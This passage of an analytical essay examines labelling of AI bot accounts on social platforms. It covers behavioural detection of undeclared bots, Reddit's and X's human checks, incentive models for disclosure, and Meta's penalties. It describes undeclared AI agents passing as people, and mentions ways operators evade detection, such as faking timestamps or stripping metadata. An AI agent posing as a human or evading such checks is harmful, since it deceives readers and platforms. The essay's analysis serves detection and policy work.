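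The second step of the argument is that, as more honest operators label their bots, readers may start to assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person. Each honest label would then make hidden bots slightly more convincing. astral100 calls the readers' assumption "the exact wrong conclusion" and credits part of the point to Hailey, who works in trust and safety and thinks that state actors and spam rings benefit directly when honest operators disclose.

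Suppose a network has 800 accounts run by people, 150 bots with honest operators and 50 bots whose operators hide them. Without labels, a random account has a 20% chance of being a bot and a 5% chance of being a hidden one. Once the honest operators label their bots, 850 accounts have no label and 50 of those are bots, so an unlabelled account has about a 6% chance of being a bot. A missing label is therefore some evidence that a person runs the account, contrary to astral100's claim that it means nothing. But the chance that the account is a deceptive bot has risen slightly, from 5% to 6%. A reader who becomes less careful because most bots now have labels has misjudged the risk, since the honest bots were never the main danger. The essay gives no evidence that readers make this mistake.

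astral100 carried an `ai-agent` label from a community labelling service when it wrote the essay, and its biography named its operator. It asks readers not to let its own compliance make unlabelled accounts look more trustworthy. It also has an interest in the outcome, because by May it was developing a service that labels bots by their behaviour, as it disclosed at the time. Readers can check the reasoning without trusting the author, though, and the first step is hard to dispute.

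The essay recommends treating a label as useful information when there is one, keeping behavioural detection as the main defence, and combining both with checks on operators and an account's reputation in its community. It also warns platforms against restricting declared agents more heavily than undeclared ones, since that would give operators a reason not to declare them.

### Detecting bots from their behaviour

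Software that runs on a timer, or that reacts when somebody posts a certain word, tends to leave patterns that a person wouldn't. Anyone can look for these patterns on the AT Protocol because an account's whole repository is public. In spring 2026 a Bluesky user called surfdude29 downloaded the repositories of two undeclared accounts, Promptslinger and alexavee.me, and searched them for signs of automation. Neither account added a bot label when surfdude29 asked.

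The table lists the main findings, as astral100 reported them, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Evidence | What the analysis found | How a person might produce the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | 58% of Promptslinger's 3,265 posts followed one sequence: a like, a follow and a reply, all within a second | By using a script that adds the like and the follow |
| Seconds on the clock | alexavee.me's posts clustered between six and ten seconds past the minute, and seven times as many as expected fell on exactly zero seconds | By scheduling posts in advance, which explains the zeros better than the cluster |
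| Volume | Promptslinger posted about 142 times a day, and 95% of the posts were replies | By spending most of the day on Bluesky |
| Daily rhythm | Promptslinger went silent for the same six hours every day, while alexavee.me made 48 posts between 2 and 4 a.m. in its claimed time zone | By sleeping regularly, or by sleeping badly |
| Repeated wording | Promptslinger used "wait" 218 times, "tbh" 155 times and variations on "doing the heavy lifting" 64 times | By having verbal habits |
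| History | alexavee.me only liked posts and followed people for three months before it began to post | By being a cautious newcomer |
| Life story | alexavee.me's personal details contradicted one another across more than ten posts | By lying |

The timing evidence is the strongest. People don't time their posts to the second, so about one post in 60, or 1.7%, should fall on any given second of the minute. Seven times that rate is nearly 12%, which would be very unlikely by chance over hundreds of posts. astral100 attributes the cluster to a timer that started the program on the minute, after which the language model took several seconds to write. Promptslinger's sequences are even harder to explain without software, because nobody can like a post, follow its author and write a reply by hand within one second.

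The daily rhythms are much weaker evidence. The analysis treats a regular nightly silence as suspicious in one account and the lack of one as suspicious in the other, and a method that counts both against an account could make almost anyone look like a bot. The wording is also less striking than the totals suggest, since Promptslinger used "wait" about once in every 15 posts and plenty of people may do the same. A comparison with other Bluesky users would have helped show whether that rate is unusual. Still, one person is unlikely to match several of these patterns at once, so together they are good evidence that software ran the accounts.

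Signs of automation don't rule out a person's involvement. Someone could have read and approved every one of Promptslinger's replies before software posted them, though at 142 a day that would have taken a lot of reading. The patterns also don't reveal who the operator was. astral100 describes alexavee.me as political astroturfing (a fake show of grassroots support) because the account combined an invented persona with progressive hashtags, but a lone enthusiast with a script could leave the same traces as a paid campaign.

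Failing to find patterns proves even less, because the software that publishes a post on the AT Protocol also writes its timestamp, so an operator can add a few random seconds or make up the time. A service that recorded when each post arrived would catch false timestamps, but not real delays such as the Zurich researchers used on Reddit. The analysis also can't show how often its methods would mistake a person for a bot, because astral100 reports no test of them on accounts known to be run by people.

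Detection is likely to work worst on the agents that are most skilled at conversation. In *The Labeler as Mechanism Design* (May 2026), astral100 guessed that behavioural signals could catch over 90% of bots that post on a timer, about 70% of those that chase likes and followers, and perhaps 10% of conversational agents. These are rough estimates by the developer of one detection service, but the order makes sense because agents leave fewer detectable signs the more they behave like people.

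Platforms have more evidence than volunteers do, such as login records and device data, which may be why Reddit spotted most of the Zurich accounts when the forum's members hadn't. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts. PPC Land stresses that this figure is long-standing and does not reflect a new crackdown. In July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Neither figure shows how many bots each platform missed or how many people it removed by mistake.

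### Reddit's and X's checks

Reddit announced its human verification scheme on 25 March 2026, together with the App label for permitted bots. It checks only accounts whose behaviour suggests automation, such as very fast posting, and may restrict those that fail. The accounts checked may include those run by web agents, which operate Reddit through a browser and never register as apps. Huffman, the chief executive, told users that the checks would be rare.

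Reddit wants to confirm that a person is behind an account without learning who they are, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. It prefers to start with passkeys, and Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that verification would rely on passkeys and Apple's Face ID for now. Reddit was also considering World ID, which uses biometrics to confirm that somebody is a distinct individual. It calls government identity documents the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option and would use them only where the law requires it. Slashdot reports that age-verification laws do so in the UK, Australia and some US states, so this option has little to do with bots.

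X introduced a similar check in October 2026. When its systems detect activity that suggests a bot, X asks the user to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also planned to let people pass the check by waving a hand in front of the camera, which Hutchinson thinks could be less intrusive.

### What each method proves

A human check can prove that a person was present, that this person hasn't already verified another account, or who the person is. The methods that Reddit and X have adopted for suspected bots mostly prove only that a person was present.

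| Method | A person was present | The person is unique | Who the person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Probably | No | No |
| Face ID or Touch ID | Yes, somebody enrolled on the device | No | No |
| Hand wave | Yes, if the video is live and genuine | No | No |
| Selfie video | Yes, if the video is live and genuine | Only if the platform compares faces across accounts | Only if someone matches the face to a known identity |
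| World ID | Yes, at enrolment | Yes, within World ID | No |
| Government identity document | Only with a live check that the holder is there | Mostly | Yes, to the company that checks it |

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The user's device or password manager keeps the private key, and the website keeps the public one. To verify an account, the site sends a random number, the user unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number and returns it. This shows that the key was available and that someone probably unlocked it. Reddit concedes that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something". A person can also create a separate passkey for every account they own, and nothing in the keys would link those accounts.

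Face ID similarly compares the face in front of the phone with the one the owner enrolled, and gives the app only the result. This is good for privacy, but an operator with 20 accounts could pass the check for all 20 on the same phone.

Selfie videos need liveness detection, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining liveness detection*, defines as techniques for deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person physically present at the sensor. Without it, an operator could hold up a photograph. An operator might also try to replace the camera's picture with an AI-generated video, so the test has to keep up with the tools for making fakes. Even a perfect test would only show that somebody was there, and X could not tell from it whether the same person had passed for another account under a different name.

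Unlike the simpler methods, World ID can prove to a site that a user is one distinct person without supplying a name. Its maker, Tools for Humanity, creates this proof by scanning the person's eyes with a device called the Orb. The proof hinders large bot networks only if the platform also limits the number of accounts per person. With a limit of one, an operator would need a thousand willing people to run a thousand accounts.

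### People whom a platform wrongly suspects

Most accounts on a large platform belong to people, so even an accurate detector can flag more people than bots. Suppose a platform has a million accounts run by people and 10,000 hidden bots, and its detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the people. The detector would flag 9,000 bots and 10,000 people. If the platform suspended every flagged account, more than half of the suspensions would be mistakes.

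Human verification is a good answer to this problem, because most of the 10,000 people can prove they are human and keep their accounts. But some won't have a suitable phone, and others may not want to show their face to a company they distrust. Appeals can also fail. PPC Land describes a woman whose account Instagram wrongly flagged as automated. She submitted videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no way to reach a human reviewer.

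Detection errors may also affect some people more than others. In *FATe of Bots*, Ng, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 papers on detection algorithms from 2015 to 2024 and found that many of the datasets came from X, centred on political events and consisted largely of English posts. A detector trained on those posts may misclassify ordinary behaviour in other languages or on other platforms. They also warn that algorithmic bias makes some demographic groups more likely to be classified as bots. They recommend easier appeals and clearer explanations of why an account was classified as a bot, but acknowledge that too much detail can help operators avoid detection.

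Reddit's use of user reports creates another risk. The company wants to consider both formal reports and comments that call someone a bot. A group that dislikes a member's opinions could coordinate such comments to trigger a check. PPC Land notes that Huffman's announcement described no specific safeguards against this. Reddit could reduce the risk by using reports only to decide which accounts to examine, and by sending a check only if the account's own activity also looks automated.

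How serious the privacy objection is depends on the verification method. A passkey reveals almost nothing about its owner, but a leaked identity document can put someone in danger. Reddit's age checks in the UK show one way to reduce that risk. An outside company, Persona, examines the document or photo and keeps it for at most seven days, while Reddit stores only the result and the user's date of birth, according to FIDO Alliance's *reddit implements mandatory id verification for uk users under online safety act*. Users still have to trust Persona to delete the files. Bateman and Pickles (2026), in *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?*, raise the broader worry that people could be forced to prove who they are online and that democracy would suffer. Pickles is the chief policy officer of Tools for Humanity, which has a commercial interest in convincing people that they can prove they are human without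 giving up privacy.

### A verified person can still let an agent post

A check for whether a user is human tests an account at one moment. An operator can pass it with a fingerprint and restart the agent a minute later. The platform could repeat the check, but the operator could pass again, and frequent checks would annoy other users.

Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that biometric checks should also tie a person's deliberate approval to specific actions. On a social platform, this could mean asking for a fingerprint before each post. An agent couldn't then run unattended, and a network of a thousand accounts would need many fingerprints. But a person can approve a post without reading it, so Promptslinger's operator could have approved a whole day's replies in a few minutes.

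Even careful human approval of each comment wouldn't have exposed the Zurich experiment, because the researchers already reviewed every comment and could have supplied a passkey, selfie or fingerprint for each one. Limiting each verified person to one account would have been a much bigger obstacle, since the experiment used more than 30 accounts.

Reddit also allows people to write with AI. Huffman described AI writing as annoying but part of how people will communicate, and left communities to set their own rules. Someone who pastes every comment from a chatbot would therefore pass Reddit's check legitimately, although readers would be talking to much the same machine as if an agent had posted the comments.

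A post written by a person can also be insincere. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that a company can buy an old Reddit account, post a fake customer review and boost it with about 40 cents' worth of upvotes. As of November 2026, Reddit still checked only accounts it already suspected. Checking every account would catch some of the software behind such schemes, but an employee who wrote a fake review would pass.

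### Why detection still needs declarations

Supporters of labels can reply that neither detecting automation nor verifying people replaces labelling. A human check is useful when a platform doesn't know whether software runs an account, but it has no purpose once the operator has declared that it does. A declared storm-warning bot would fail the check every time, which would only confirm what the platform already knew.

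Reddit's scheme partly works this way. Global Dating Insights reports that if Reddit suspects an account without the App label is automated, it may ask the account to verify that a human is behind it. Reddit's September rule on recommendations also let operators either register their automation or verify a person. Without a way to declare automation, an honest operator would have to pass the bot off as human or lose its account.

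Declarations also make detection easier. In the earlier example, the honest operators' labels reduced the number of accounts to investigate from 1,000 to 850 without hiding any of the 50 deceptive bots. Labels may mislead readers who trust unmarked accounts too much, but they save work for moderators looking for undeclared bots. Detectors can also compare a declared agent's behaviour with what its operator promised. astral100 gives the example of an agent that starts conversations even though its operator claims it replies only when mentioned.

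This division of labour depends on platforms leaving honest bots alone. Bluesky's moderators suspended Amebo, a clearly labelled bot that answered questions about a 2026 AT Protocol conference, on the account's first day. They gave no reason and eventually restored it. astral100 takes the case as evidence that labelling exposes a bot to enforcement, but one unexplained suspension can't show that the label was the cause. X's position is more worrying. Its rules permit labelled bots, but Social Media Today reported that its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned in February that X would probably suspend any account if "a human is not tapping on the screen", even if the owner was only experimenting. An operator who believed him would have good reason not to turn on the label.

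Detection, in turn, gives operators a reason to declare. Hiding a bot is worthwhile if the operator's gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. On astral100's estimates, a bot that posts on a timer has a 90% chance of being caught, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain would deter its operator. For a conversational agent with a 10% chance, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain. The behavioural labelling service that astral100 describes imposes a much smaller penalty, since its labels are advisory and expire after seven days.

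The service keeps its penalties light because it assumes that wrongly labelling a person does more harm than missing a bot. Harsher penalties would deter more operators but would also do more harm to people wrongly labelled as bots. astral100 would rather reward declared agents, for example by giving them priority in some feeds. That might persuade a research bot's operator who was worried about stigma, but it would do little to persuade someone whose book sales depend on readers believing that the bot recommending the books is a real nurse.

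## Whether operators declare truthfully

Whether a self-interested operator declares an agent depends on the same trade-off between the gain from hiding it and the expected penalty. If L is the loss that a label would cause, q the chance of being caught and P the penalty, the operator declares when:

L < q × P

Suppose a label would lose an operator 30 units of money or attention because some readers ignore labelled accounts, and the platform imposes a penalty of 100 units on every undeclared agent it catches. If it catches 20% of them, the average penalty is 20 and the operator doesn't declare, but if it catches 40%, the average penalty is 40 and the operator does. The decision changes at 30%. A platform that couldn't catch more than 20% could raise the penalty above 150 instead. But if an operator would lose 300 from a label, as whoever ran the fake community that sold books might, a penalty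 of 100 wouldn't be enough even if the platform caught every undeclared agent.

The rule is a simplification. A platform that catches an undeclared agent will probably label it as well, so the operator bears the loss from being labelled in addition to the penalty. This lowers the break-even detection rate in the example from 30% to about 23%. But a label may also attract harsher treatment from moderators, as astral100 fears after Bluesky suspended a clearly labelled bot, and that risk adds to the loss from declaring.

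### A model of self-disclosure

People who use AI to make posts similarly choose whether to disclose it. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform such as YouTube that shares revenue with its creators. The platform first decides whether to require disclosure of AI use and, if so, how heavily to penalise creators who hide it. Each creator then decides whether to use AI and whether to disclose it, and viewers respond to the content and its label.

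In the model, a human-made post has a quality of 1 and costs c to make. An AI-made post has quality v and costs a fraction δ of that. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue. When viewers know that a post is AI-made, they value it at a fraction f of its quality. This fraction is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, and might be low for an AI-made diary and high for an AI-made tutorial. The platform's detector is right with probability β, which is assumed to be more than one half. A creator caught hiding AI use pays a penalty p, and viewers mark the post down by a further factor k.

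| The creator's choice | Payoff under mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|
| Work without AI | (1 − r) − c |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − r) × [β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc |
| Use AI and disclose it | (1 − r) × fv − δc |

Comparing the last two rows gives a fuller version of the simple rule. A creator who uses AI discloses it when v(1 − f) is less than β × [v(1 − fk) + p]. The left side is the value the label takes away. The right side is the chance of detection times everything the creator then loses, including viewers' trust and the penalty.

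The paper illustrates its results with a detection rate of 60%, a commission of 30%, a production cost of 0.5 and a trust factor of 0.8. If AI content is also as good as human work and costs half as much, the equations give 51% of creators working without AI, 26% hiding their AI use and 23% disclosing it when there is no penalty. A penalty worth 11% of a human-made post's revenue is enough to end the hiding. Just under half of the creators who had hidden their AI use then disclose it, and the rest go back to working without AI.

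In this model, mandatory disclosure always makes AI use more transparent and reduces creators' total profit. It raises the platform's profit only when the quality of AI content and the savings from using it are both moderate. In that range, the rule discourages AI use mainly among creators whose audiences dislike it. When AI content is better than human work, the rule lowers the average quality of posts because some creators give up AI to avoid the label. As AI improves, the platform's most profitable penalty for hiding AI use changes from one that deters all hiding to one that deters only some, and finally to zero.

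Wu and colleagues also find that once AI content is valuable enough, better detection lowers the platform's profit, because exposing a popular post as AI-made reduces the revenue the platform shares. Platforms may therefore be less interested than their users in catching hidden AI use.

### Applying the model to accounts

The model covers single posts, and several of its assumptions change when an operator has to label a whole account. The label then affects everything the account publishes, so the loss is larger. The platform also gets more chances to detect the agent. If each post carried an independent 1% risk of detection, an agent would have an 87% chance of getting caught within 200 posts. The risks aren't independent, though, because an agent that evades a detector once will often evade it again.

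The severity of a suspension depends on what the account is worth to its operator. An operator who opens accounts in bulk loses little compared with one who has spent years building an audience, unless the platform knows which other accounts to penalise.

More importantly, creators in the model can make the posts themselves if their audiences hate AI. An operator with a thousand fake accounts can't write every post by hand, so under a penalty they can only hide the agents or give them up. Where creators in the model would go back to human work, operators on a social network might therefore stay hidden.

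The detection rate may also be much lower than the 50% that the model requires it to exceed. astral100 guessed that behavioural signals catch perhaps 10% of conversational agents. If the model's equations still held at 10%, the penalty needed to end hiding in the example would rise from 11% of a human-made post's revenue to more than three times that revenue.

Some accounts would gain from a label, although the model doesn't allow for this because f can't exceed 1. Readers may trust a tide table more when they know software copies it directly from the official source. Operators of such bots don't need the threat of a penalty to declare them.

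### Labels on Bluesky

Agent operators on Bluesky risk very little by leaving out the bot label, and astral100 says they lose "nothing". Under the incentive rule, only operators who expect to lose nothing by using the label should use it. Yet astral100 reports that roughly 59% of the agents it has tracked carry the label. Many operators apparently regard it as harmless, useful or polite.

The 59% figure comes from one observer, astral100, and the essay that gives it doesn't report how many agents astral100 tracked or how it found them. Labelled agents are easier to find than agents that pass for people, so the true share is probably lower. If astral100 tracked 100 agents and missed 100 unlabelled ones, the true share would be about 30%. Counting accounts can also give a few operators too much weight. The Dead Internet Collective runs 82 openly labelled AI accounts, and if astral100 counted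 all of them, one group's decision to label could explain much of the total.

astral100 also describes the 59% as agents that interact when invited, provide value and "do it right". That can't be correct, because the same essay treats Curation Lab, the account that posted unwanted art criticism every two minutes, as both labelled and harmful. The figure measures how many agents carry the label and not how many behave well.

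In spring 2026, the Bluesky user surfdude29 asked undeclared accounts to add a label. Of the three results astral100 reports, Askew-AI added the label within hours, while Promptslinger and alexavee.me, the two accounts whose posting records surfdude29 analysed, did not. astral100 concludes that voluntary labels "sort for good faith, not for risk". astral100 denies that the sample is too small, but it can't be used to estimate how many operators would refuse, especially since surfdude29 chose accounts that had already attracted suspicion. Askew-AI's quick response does suggest that some operators leave the label out by oversight, in which case a polite request may be enough. A credible threat from Bluesky might have persuaded the operator of alexavee.me, who had more than 5,000 followers to lose.

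### How often platforms catch undisclosed material

Good figures on how often platforms catch undeclared accounts are hard to find. The best recent evidence comes from labels on AI-generated images and videos. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for 15 keywords related to risks to society, such as "war" and "flood", and five related to AI. Three of the researchers then checked a random sample of 500 posts against the European Commission's definition of a deepfake, with at least two of them judging each post.

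The sample contained 75 deepfakes, 43 of them from the searches on risky subjects. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. The median deepfake in the sample had 160,000 views.

The 33% includes labels that creators added themselves, so it isn't quite a detection rate. The platforms' detection rate for undeclared posts could be anywhere from 0 of 29, if creators added all 14 labels, to 14 of 43, if the platforms added them all. The researchers also couldn't count fakes that fooled them, which makes detection look better than it is, or posts that the platforms had already removed, which makes it look worse.

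A second test avoids the problem of self-labelling. The researchers made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them without declaring anything, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. These results probably overstate the platforms' performance, because 15 of the 17 files still contained metadata or other signals that identified them as AI-made, which an operator determined to hide a file's origin would remove. Even with these signals in place, some platforms missed material made with other platforms' AI tools.

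Detection rates can change quickly. Instagram labelled 14% of AI-made files in an earlier upload test cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, and 82% in their own test. The two tests used different tools, so improvement may not explain the whole difference. YouTube labelled a much larger share of posts from the third quarter of 2026 than of earlier posts, perhaps because it introduced a new detection system in May.

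The audit also summarises an August 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics of TikTok accounts that used AI agents to produce their content. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and disclosed AI in the captions of another 12%. TikTok itself had labelled 1%. If these groups didn't overlap, TikTok labelled about one in 58 of the posts that creators hadn't disclosed. TikTok's detection has probably improved since then, but the study gives reason to doubt that a platform will recognise an agent just because it posts constantly.

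Under the simple incentive rule, the penalty has to be at least 1.6 times the loss from the label if the detection rate is 61%, three times the loss if it is 33%, and 58 times if it is one in 58. None of these rates applies to agents that post only text, because the audit's annotators judged only images and videos.

### What an observer can infer from a label

How useful a label is to an observer depends on which operators use it. Imagine a network with 900 accounts that belong to people and 100 that are agents. In line with astral100's figure, 59 of the agents carry a label. Twenty agents are harmful, but only one of them is labelled, so the other 19 are among the 41 unlabelled agents.

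| What the observer knows about an account | Chance that it is an agent | Chance that it is a harmful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 in 1,000, or 10% | 20 in 1,000, or 2.0% |
| It has a label | 59 in 59, or 100% | 1 in 59, or 1.7% |
| It has no label | 41 in 941, or 4.4% | 19 in 941, or 2.0% |
| It has no label, but other evidence shows that it is an agent | 41 in 41, or 100% | 19 in 41, or 46% |

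In this example, a label proves that an account is automated, because we assume that no person uses one. It is also good evidence that an agent is harmless, since 20% of all agents are harmful but only 1.7% of labelled ones are. An account without a label is less likely to be an agent but no less likely to be a harmful agent, much as in the earlier example of honest and hidden bots.

A missing label becomes informative once the observer has other evidence that the account is automated, such as replies that appear within a second of each post. Nearly half of the unlabelled agents are harmful, so checking unlabelled accounts for automation is a good way to find harmful agents. Real detectors also flag people, which lowers the share of flagged accounts that are harmful agents. If the detector found all 41 unlabelled agents but also flagged nine of the 900 people, that share would be 38%.

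These results depend on harmful agents mostly staying unlabelled. If 12 of the 20 had labels, about 20% of both labelled and unlabelled agents would be harmful, so an observer could learn nothing about an agent's intentions from whether it was labelled. That could happen if readers came to trust labelled agents so much that dishonest operators wanted the label too.

### False and misleading declarations

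Declaring nothing is the simplest way for an operator to avoid the drawbacks of a label, and it leaves no false statement for anyone to check. Other operators declare something but mislead people about the details.

An account can name a false operator, as in the invented case of Ferry Facts and the city library. A true name may be almost as useless if it leads to an empty account. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, found that 71.1% of the accounts listed as running agents had a default picture and no biography. The owners may not have bothered to fill in a profile, but a reader with a complaint would have learned little about them.

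An operator can also state a harmless purpose and use the agent for something else. *Form Without Function* compared agents' biographies with their behaviour and found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their biography's topic. The vocabulary of the biographies and the posts overlapped by only 2.3%. Many biographies were generic descriptions of an AI assistant, which could truthfully post about almost anything, so these figures don't measure lying. They do suggest that a free-text biography is a poor guide to what an agent will do, even when nobody is trying to deceive.

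An accurate label can help hide a harmful purpose if people take it as a sign of good intentions. Curation Lab, an accurately labelled bot, may be an example. It had published 1,249 posts and had 12 followers when astral100 described it, so the label had not attracted much of an audience. There is no evidence that its operator added the label to gain trust, but a reader who had found labelled bots nearly always harmless might have looked less closely at the digital collectibles behind this one.

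Moltbook is the reverse case, because people there pose as agents. Few people would falsely label themselves as bots on Bluesky, but on Moltbook the whole attraction was that the posters were agents. Posts in which agents seemed to claim consciousness or start religions drew worldwide attention, and the price of a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800%. A person who wanted some of that attention had a reason to declare automation falsely, since the label in the incentive rule now brought a gain rather than a loss.

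Moltbook's checks did not stop this. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) explains that an owner typically claimed an agent through a social media post that linked the two. Such a post shows that somebody controls the social media account, but not who writes what appears on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that the site also required agents to pass a test before posting, but people could get past it. 10a Labs also found two spam campaigns that published thousands of posts within minutes. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that outsiders can't determine whether a given account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one, because Moltbook doesn't verify this.

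*The Moltbook Illusion* tried to separate these groups by when they posted. Many of the site's agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, usually four hours or more. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, the study divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. An agent that posted every four hours would score close to zero, and one that posted in irregular bursts would score above one. The study classed 15.3% of the accounts as autonomous, with scores below 0.5, and 54.8% as influenced by people, with scores above one. The remaining 29.9% were unclear.

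A 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook tested the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which fits close human involvement. However, owners who watch their agents closely would reconnect them first whether or not they also dictate the posts. The study also found no link between timing and other possible signs of human influence, such as promotional language. Moreover, an agent whose owner sometimes prompts it to post is still an agent. The 54.8% figure is therefore better evidence of irregular posting than of people pretending to be agents.

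The number of declared agents was misleading too. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 agents per account.

### Meta's penalties for missing labels

Instagram, which Meta owns, has tried to make declaring more attractive to operators than hiding. In May 2026 it introduced an optional "AI creator" label for accounts and said the label would not affect how it recommended their posts, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. At that point, operators had no reason to fear that the recommendation system would penalize them, whether or not they declared.

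On 31 August, Instagram renamed the label "AI generated profile" and began to limit the reach of profiles that feature an AI-generated person without it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*, quotes the company's explanation that people dislike finding out later that a profile that seemed human shows someone who doesn't exist. Net Influencer reports that Instagram notifies the profiles it detects. These profiles can become ineligible for recommendation in places such as Reels and Explore, and can regain eligibility by adding the label. Profiles that add it voluntarily lose no reach.

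This is a sensible use of the incentive rule. Instagram can't stop its users from disliking AI profiles, but it can promise not to add to the loss this causes, and it can make hiding more expensive for accounts that earn money from recommendations. The labelling requirement depends on what a profile shows, though, not on who or what operates it. A person who posts pictures of an invented model by hand needs the label, while an agent that argues about politics behind a cartoon picture apparently doesn't.

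The August penalty may also be too easy to reverse. Suppose an operator would lose 30 over a year by labelling its profile, and Instagram is certain to catch an unlabelled profile after six months. The operator could wait until it is caught, then add the label and lose 15 over the rest of the year. Even if it lost another 5 during the period without recommendations, its total loss would be 20, less than the 30 it would lose by declaring at the start. To remove the advantage of waiting, Instagram would have to penalise the months already spent without a label as well as the continuing lack of one.

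Meta's wider rule of 2 December 2026 gives operators some reason to disclose AI use before they are caught. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram now require labels on realistic AI-generated images, as they already did for video and audio, and limit the reach of unlabelled posts. A creator can make a post eligible for recommendation again by disclosing the AI use, or can ask for a review if Meta has made a mistake. But accounts that repeatedly leave out the label will no longer be recommended to new audiences.

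The effect will depend on how many unlabelled posts Meta finds. Harrison Dupré doubts that enforcement will be effective, pointing to the fake veterans and faith healers already common on Meta's platforms. InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) notes that Meta admits its detection can make mistakes or miss content. Instagram's result in the September upload test is more encouraging, but most of the files tested still carried signs of their origin.

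Reduced reach is also a weak threat to agents that don't need recommendations. Promptslinger, for example, found its readers mostly by replying to people directly. If its operator moved it to Instagram and it posted only text, the December rule wouldn't require a label, and losing recommendations would affect it very little.

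## How people respond to labelled accounts

Instagram justified its penalties for unlabelled AI profiles by saying that people dislike finding out later that a profile shows someone who doesn't exist. A label spares them that surprise, but it can also raise their trust in the account, if they give it credit for being open, or lower it, if they think less of anything a machine posts. Labels help readers place their trust better if they lead readers to trust accurate accounts more relative to inaccurate ones.

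Suppose readers rate two automated accounts out of ten for trustworthiness. One posts accurate information and the other doesn't.

| Effect of the label | Accurate account | Inaccurate account | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Builds trust | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Lowers trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Makes trust better placed | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, average trust falls from 5 to 4, but readers are better off because they are less likely to believe the wrong account. Researchers can detect this only by varying the accuracy of the posts as well as the label, and few do.

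### Labels on accounts

Most research concerns labelled messages or one-to-one chatbots, but in two recent experiments labelled accounts appeared alongside other accounts. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether AI should be used in healthcare. At three points in the chat, a bot called Alex raised an argument nobody had mentioned. In the larger of the paper's two studies, with 2,611 people in the UK, the researchers varied the words after Alex's name.

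Groups without the bot raised an average of 15.4 distinct arguments, compared with 17.4 for groups with "Alex (Moderator)" and 16.6 for groups with "Alex (AI Moderator)". The average was 16.2 when Alex took part without a tag and 16.4 with the tag "Alex (AI Participant)". Mentioning AI in the tag went with slightly fewer arguments when the bot was a moderator and slightly more when it was a participant, but neither difference was statistically significant. People rated discussions with a moderator bot as less representative, on questions such as how well their own views were represented and how freely they could speak, whether or not the tag mentioned AI.

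A declared bot can evidently still be useful to a group. It is less clear that the label had no effect, because Alex began every message with "Have you considered", and some people may have guessed it was a bot without the label.

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested responses on Reddit in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users and gave most of them an award worth one dollar. Some awards came from an account that looked like an ordinary person's, and others from an obvious bot whose message began "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message also praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. A control group received nothing.

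Recipients were significantly more likely to write back to the apparent human than to the bot. This doesn't necessarily mean they distrusted the bot, since there is little point in thanking a program. Neither account's awards made people post more. People who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer posts and comments over the next 12 hours than the control group (p = 0.027) and fewer words in total (p = 0.009).

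The lottery result is weak evidence against bot labels. The experiment compared eight kinds of award with no award, and a standard correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. Comparing lottery awards from the bot with those from the apparent human would isolate the label's effect, and the study reports no significant difference in later activity between the two. People may simply have disliked learning that their award was random.

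### Labels and persuasion

Experiments on persuasion mostly find that a label saying only that AI wrote a message does little to change how persuasive the message is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

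The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so a label might have removed up to about a fifth of the effect. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, while party, education and experience with AI made no significant difference.

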